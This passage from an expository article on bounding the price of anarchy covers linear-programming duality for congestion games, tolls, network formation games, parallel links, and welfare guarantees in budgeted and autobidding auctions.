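A job's cost is its weight times the delay. In the optimum each job has its own machine, and the total cost is 5. (Nadav and Roughgarden print 3, which leaves out the weights, but their bounds fit a total of 5.) If the proof weights both jobs' moves to an optimum equally, the best bound is 16/9, or 1.78. Weighting the heavy job's move by 23/24 and the light job's by 5/12 lowers the bound to 49/30, or 1.63. If the proof may also use moves to the other machine, the bound falls to 1.51. This is exact, because it is the ratio in the equilibrium where the heavy job uses the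 first machine with probability 0.6 and the light job uses it with probability 2/3.

### From one game to a class of games

The program for a single game quickly becomes too large. With ten players and ten strategies each, it has only 100 equilibrium inequalities but ten billion unknowns. To bound a whole class of congestion games, researchers use a different program whose unknowns describe the game itself.

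In *A Unifying Tool for Bounding the Quality of Non-Cooperative Solutions*, Bilò (2011) applied this kind of program to congestion games with players of different sizes. He pointed out that the solution also gives clues about the worst game, because only loads whose constraints hold with equality can occur in it.

Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, found a version small enough to solve for many players. The number of constraints grows only with the square of the number of players, and the answer is the exact price of anarchy. For affine costs, the main constraints are

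y² − ρz² + ν · [z² − y(z + 1)] ≥ 0

for all whole numbers z and y up to the number of players, where z is a resource's load in equilibrium and y its load in the optimum. The program maximizes ρ, and the price of anarchy is 1/ρ. With many players the solution is ν = 3/5 and ρ = 2/5, which gives the familiar 5/2.

The constraints that hold with equality are those with y = 1 and z equal to 1 or 2. A resource with z = 2 makes staying at the equilibrium less attractive, because its users' costs total 4 and a player who moved there would have a cost of 3. A resource with z = 1 makes staying more attractive by the same amount, because its user has a cost of 1 and a newcomer would have a cost of 2. When there are equal numbers of the two, the players are indifferent between staying and deviating. The three-player game that attains 5/2 has three of each.

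Chandan and colleagues developed the program for roads with tolls, where ordinary smoothness gives poor bounds. Suppose both links in the two-player game charge a toll of 1, which the operator does not count as a cost to the system. The toll changes nobody's incentives. But it raises every player's cost of deviating, and the best bound from a proof that aims at one optimum rises from 5/3 to the useless 2. Their condition subtracts what the players pay now:

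Σᵢ Jᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ Jᵢ(s) + C(s) ≤ λ · C(s\*) + μ · C(s),

where Jᵢ includes tolls and C does not. The toll now cancels, and the bound is again 5/3. A variant of the program chooses the tolls that minimize the price of anarchy.

Duality can also start from the optimum instead of the equilibrium, an approach Kulkarni and Mirrokni proposed in 2015. Roughgarden and colleagues list routing, scheduling and location games as its main applications. In Pigou's two-road example, if a fraction y of the drivers takes the narrow road, the average delay is y² + (1 − y). For any θ between 0 and 1, y² is at least θy − θ²/4, and 1 − y is at least θ(1 − y), so the average delay is at least θ − θ²/4 for every y. The drivers' delay in equilibrium is one hour. It cannot be more, because a driver could switch to the wide road. Setting θ to this delay shows that the optimum is at least 3/4 of an hour, so the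 ratio is at most 4/3. *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality* (2017) builds on this approach with linear programs that bound the optimum more closely.

### Tight classes

A class of games is tight if its worst pure equilibrium is as bad as the best smoothness bound for the class allows. Roughgarden proved that congestion games are tight for any set of permitted cost functions that are nonnegative and never fall as load rises. Vetta's utility games are also tight, and so are simultaneous second-price auctions without overbidding if valuations have diminishing returns.

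In a tight class, even a proof that uses every property of pure equilibria cannot give a better bound for the whole class than the three-line argument, and the worst-case ratio is the same for pure, mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. A particular game in the class can still have a much better ratio. The game with two links is an affine congestion game, so the class bound guarantees only a ratio of at most 5/2, but its worst ratio is 3/2 for mixed equilibria and 1 for pure ones.

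One way to narrow the class is to require that players clearly prefer the equilibrium to their strategies in the optimum. Hill and colleagues add this requirement to the linear program as a lower limit on their stability margin S. They fix the equilibrium cost at 1 and minimize the optimal cost. Each unknown measures the costs of all resources with the same pattern of use, meaning whether each player uses the resource in the equilibrium, the optimum, both or neither. With eight players and costs up to cubic, there are 262,140 unknowns.

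The dual of this program also shows why every player is indifferent in a worst case. If the proof gave no weight to player i's inequality, the ratio could be raised without limit by adding cost to a resource that only she uses, and that she uses only in the equilibrium. So every player's inequality has a positive weight, and in an optimal solution an inequality with positive weight must hold with equality.

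For polynomial costs of degree one to five, the program improves on the smoothness bound at some values of S. For three kinds of tolls, it lowers the bound as S grows, and the toll operator does not need to know S. Hill and colleagues suspect that the program's bounds are exact because it generates games that seem to attain them, but they have not proved this.

### Deviations that cut a player off

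In network formation games, the players build the network. In one version, a player's cost is 3 for each link she buys plus the sum of her distances to the other players, and it is infinite if she cannot reach one of them.

With four players, the network with the lowest total cost, 27, is a star, in which one player is connected directly to each of the others. The central player might buy all three links, or each of the other players might buy her own link to the center. Both arrangements are optimal, and both are equilibria.

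The smoothness argument fails when the target is the outcome in which the central player buys every connection and the starting point is the one in which each outer player buys her own. Each outer player's deviation is to buy nothing, and if she does this alone, she loses her only connection. The sum of the deviation costs is infinite, so no λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition, even though the two outcomes cost the same. Swapping the two outcomes fails too, because the central player's deviation is then to buy nothing, which cuts everybody off.

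The fix is to choose a deviation based on what the others have built. Suppose links cost 100 and two players are 2k links apart. If one of them bought a direct link to the other, she would also get closer to the players on the far half of the path between them. Her total distance to the other players would fall by at least 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k². In equilibrium this saving can't exceed the link's cost of 100, so k is at most 10. The same calculation for odd distances shows that no two players are more than 20 links apart.

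This deviation keeps all her existing links, so it can't disconnect her. But she has to know who is far away to choose it, so the bound holds only for pure equilibria. Roughgarden notes that in most network formation models the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is worse than the worst pure one.

### Parallel links

If each player chooses one link from the same list and delays are affine, the worst ratio for pure equilibria is 4/3. This ratio occurs with two players and two links, one whose delay equals its load and one whose delay is always 2. Both players using the first link is an equilibrium with a total delay of 4, while the optimum, with one player on each link, is 3.

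A short proof lets only some of the players deviate. Let z be a link's load in equilibrium and y its load in the optimum. Some links have more users than in the optimum and others have fewer. The total surplus equals the total shortage, so each surplus player can be matched with a vacancy. She does not gain by moving there, so her delay is at most that link's delay with z + 1 users. Since the link has a vacancy, z + 1 is at most y, so her delay is no higher than the link's delay in the optimum.

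Replacing the surplus players' delays in this way leaves y users on each overfull link, each with a delay of az + b. Their total is y(az + b), and yz is at most y² + z²/4, as in the proof for small drivers. The other links cost no more than in the optimum. Altogether,

C(s) ≤ C(s\*) + ¼ · C(s),

which gives 4/3. The "+1" that separates 5/2 from 4/3 does no harm here, because players move only to links with room for them.

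The die-rolling equilibrium rules out any smoothness proof of 4/3. A player who randomizes does not know which links will be overfull, so she cannot carry out this deviation. Roughgarden describes another proof of 4/3, which uses the fact that pure equilibria in these games minimize a certain function of the loads. That fact does not hold for mixed equilibria either.

### Bidders who can't afford the deviation

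A bidder who values an item at 100 but has a budget of 20 may be unable to bid half her value, depending on what her rivals bid. A bid of 50 costs her nothing if they bid 60, but it costs her 50 if they bid zero. The equilibrium inequality covers only deviations within her budget, so the usual proof fails.

The welfare measure has to change too. If this bidder competes with one whose value and budget are both 50, the second bidder will win, which ordinary welfare would count as a loss of half the optimum. Researchers therefore use liquid welfare, which Dobzinski and Paes Leme introduced in 2014. It caps each bidder's value at their budget, so the first bidder counts for 20 and the second for 50.

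*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* repairs the deviation by mixing it with staying out. The budget limits what a bidder pays on average. A bidder with a value of 100 and a budget of 20 makes her usual deviation with probability 0.2 and otherwise bids nothing. The usual deviation never costs more than 100, so she pays at most 20 on average. If the half-value bid earned her at least 50 − p against a rival bid of p, the mixture earns at least 10 − 0.2p. This is at least 10 − p, where 10 is half her liquid value.

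To bound the total in a first-price auction, separate the bidders by whether their equilibrium value has reached their budget. Let L₁ be the liquid welfare of those who have reached it and L₂ that of the others. Let P₁ and P₂ be the two groups' payments, and V₁ and V₂ their liquid values in the optimum. The first group needs no deviation, because each member already contributes her whole budget, so L₁ ≥ V₁. For the second group, the deviations give

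L₂ ≥ λV₂ − μ(P₁ + P₂) + P₂.

If μ is at most 1, the P₂ terms together are not negative and can be dropped. P₁ is at most L₁, since no bidder pays more on average than her value or her budget. Adding λL₁ ≥ λV₁ then gives

L₂ + (λ + μ) · L₁ ≥ λ · OPT.

The random bid used to prove the 63% guarantee without budgets has λ = 0.632 and μ = 1. With budgets, it guarantees only 0.632/1.632, or 39%. Spreading the bid more widely, with density μ/(v − b) up to (1 − e^(−1/μ))v, gives λ = μ(1 − e^(−1/μ)) and a better guarantee. At μ = 0.543, the bid goes up to 84% of the bidder's value instead of 63%, and λ = 0.457. Since λ + μ = 1, the guarantee is 46%, which is exact for coarse correlated equilibria.

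How much budgets lower the welfare guarantee depends on the auction format. The table gives the guaranteed share of optimal liquid welfare in coarse correlated equilibria when bidders know each other's values. The last three rows assume that bidders do not overbid on average.

| Auction | Without budgets | With budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous first-price, complement-free values | 63% | 46% |
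| Simultaneous first-price, subadditive values | 50% | between 33% and 46% |
| Simultaneous all-pay, subadditive values | 50% | 33% |
| Simultaneous second-price, any values | 50% | 50% |
| Generalized second-price | 43% | 39% |
| Identical units at a uniform price | 46% | 46% |

The second-price row holds even for items that complement each other, because the assumption restricts only the equilibrium bids, not the deviations. A bidder can deviate by bidding an enormous amount on exactly the items she would get in the optimum. She wins them all and pays only her rivals' bids, or stays out if that would cost more than the items are worth to her. Since the winning bids add up to at most the equilibrium's liquid welfare, that welfare is at least half the optimum.

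### Bidders who don't mind paying

Many advertisers now leave their bidding to software, often with the instruction to win as much value as possible while keeping the total payment below some fraction of that value. If we rescale the values, this means the bidder can pay no more in total than her items are worth. Such a bidder is called a value maximizer, and within that limit she does not care what she pays.

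This creates a new kind of welfare loss. Suppose Ann values item A at 1 and item B at 0.01, and Bob values only item B, at 1. The items sell in separate second-price auctions, and each bidder's target is to pay no more in total than their items are worth. Ann gets A for free, so she can bid 1.01 on B and win it at Bob's bid of 1. She has then paid 1 for items worth 1.01, which meets her target. Bob could win B only by paying 1.01, which would violate his target. Welfare is 1.01 out of a possible 2. An ordinary bidder with Ann's values would never pay 1 for B.

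Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved in 2019 that the loss in second-price auctions is never more than half the optimal welfare. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Each bidder scales her values by a single multiplier. In equilibrium the multiplier is at least 1, because winning an item that costs less than its value only loosens the constraint that her total payment not exceed her total value. So when the wrong bidder wins an item, she pays at least what it was worth to the right one. The total loss is therefore at most the total payment, which the constraint keeps at or below the welfare achieved.

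First-price auctions need an explicit deviation. The equilibrium inequality now compares values, not values minus payments, and it covers only deviations that meet the return target. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) uses a bid drawn uniformly between 0 and the bidder's value v. She never pays more than the item is worth to her, so she meets the target whatever the others bid. Against a rival bid of p, she wins with probability 1 − p/v, so her expected value is v − p. Summing over the items, welfare is at least the optimum minus the revenue. Revenue is at most welfare, so welfare is again at least half the optimum.

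If some bidders are value maximizers and others are ordinary bidders, the guarantee falls to 46%, as it does with budgets, because value maximizers enter the sum much as bidders with exhausted budgets do. Let L₁ now be the value maximizers' welfare, and multiply their inequality by λ. Since λ is smaller than μ, the prices subtracted for both groups are at most μ(P₁ + P₂), and the total is again L₂ + (λ + μ)L₁ ≥ λ · OPT. Yuan Deng and others had proved this bound in 2024 for mixed equilibria and additive values, with a much more detailed analysis of the equilibria. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues extend it to coarse correlated equilibria and complement-free values. They also cover bidders who care somewhat about payments, and the guarantee stays at one half if none of these bidders counts a dollar paid as more than 0.79 of a dollar of value.

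Reserve prices can help if the seller can roughly predict the highest value for each item. A reserve of at least half that value raises the guarantee from 50% to 67% for value maximizers and from 63% to 82% for ordinary bidders, provided that every item sells. Budgets weaken the guarantee, and if value maximizers with budgets can choose only one multiplier for all their first-price bids, there is no positive guarantee.

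Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, in second-price auctions, it is computationally hard for a seller to steer the software towards a good equilibrium. For any constant ε above zero, it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium achieves at least ½ + ε of the optimal welfare. Their proof uses markets that contain many copies of an example like Ann and Bob's. Finding some equilibrium in these markets is easy, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding a better one.

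Changing the auction may be more promising. Aranyak Mehta's *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (2022) describes a randomized auction that guarantees 52.7% when two bidders compete for each item. Mehta proves this by writing the worst equilibrium as a small linear program and giving a solution of its dual. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, whether a randomized auction can guarantee more than one half in general is still open.
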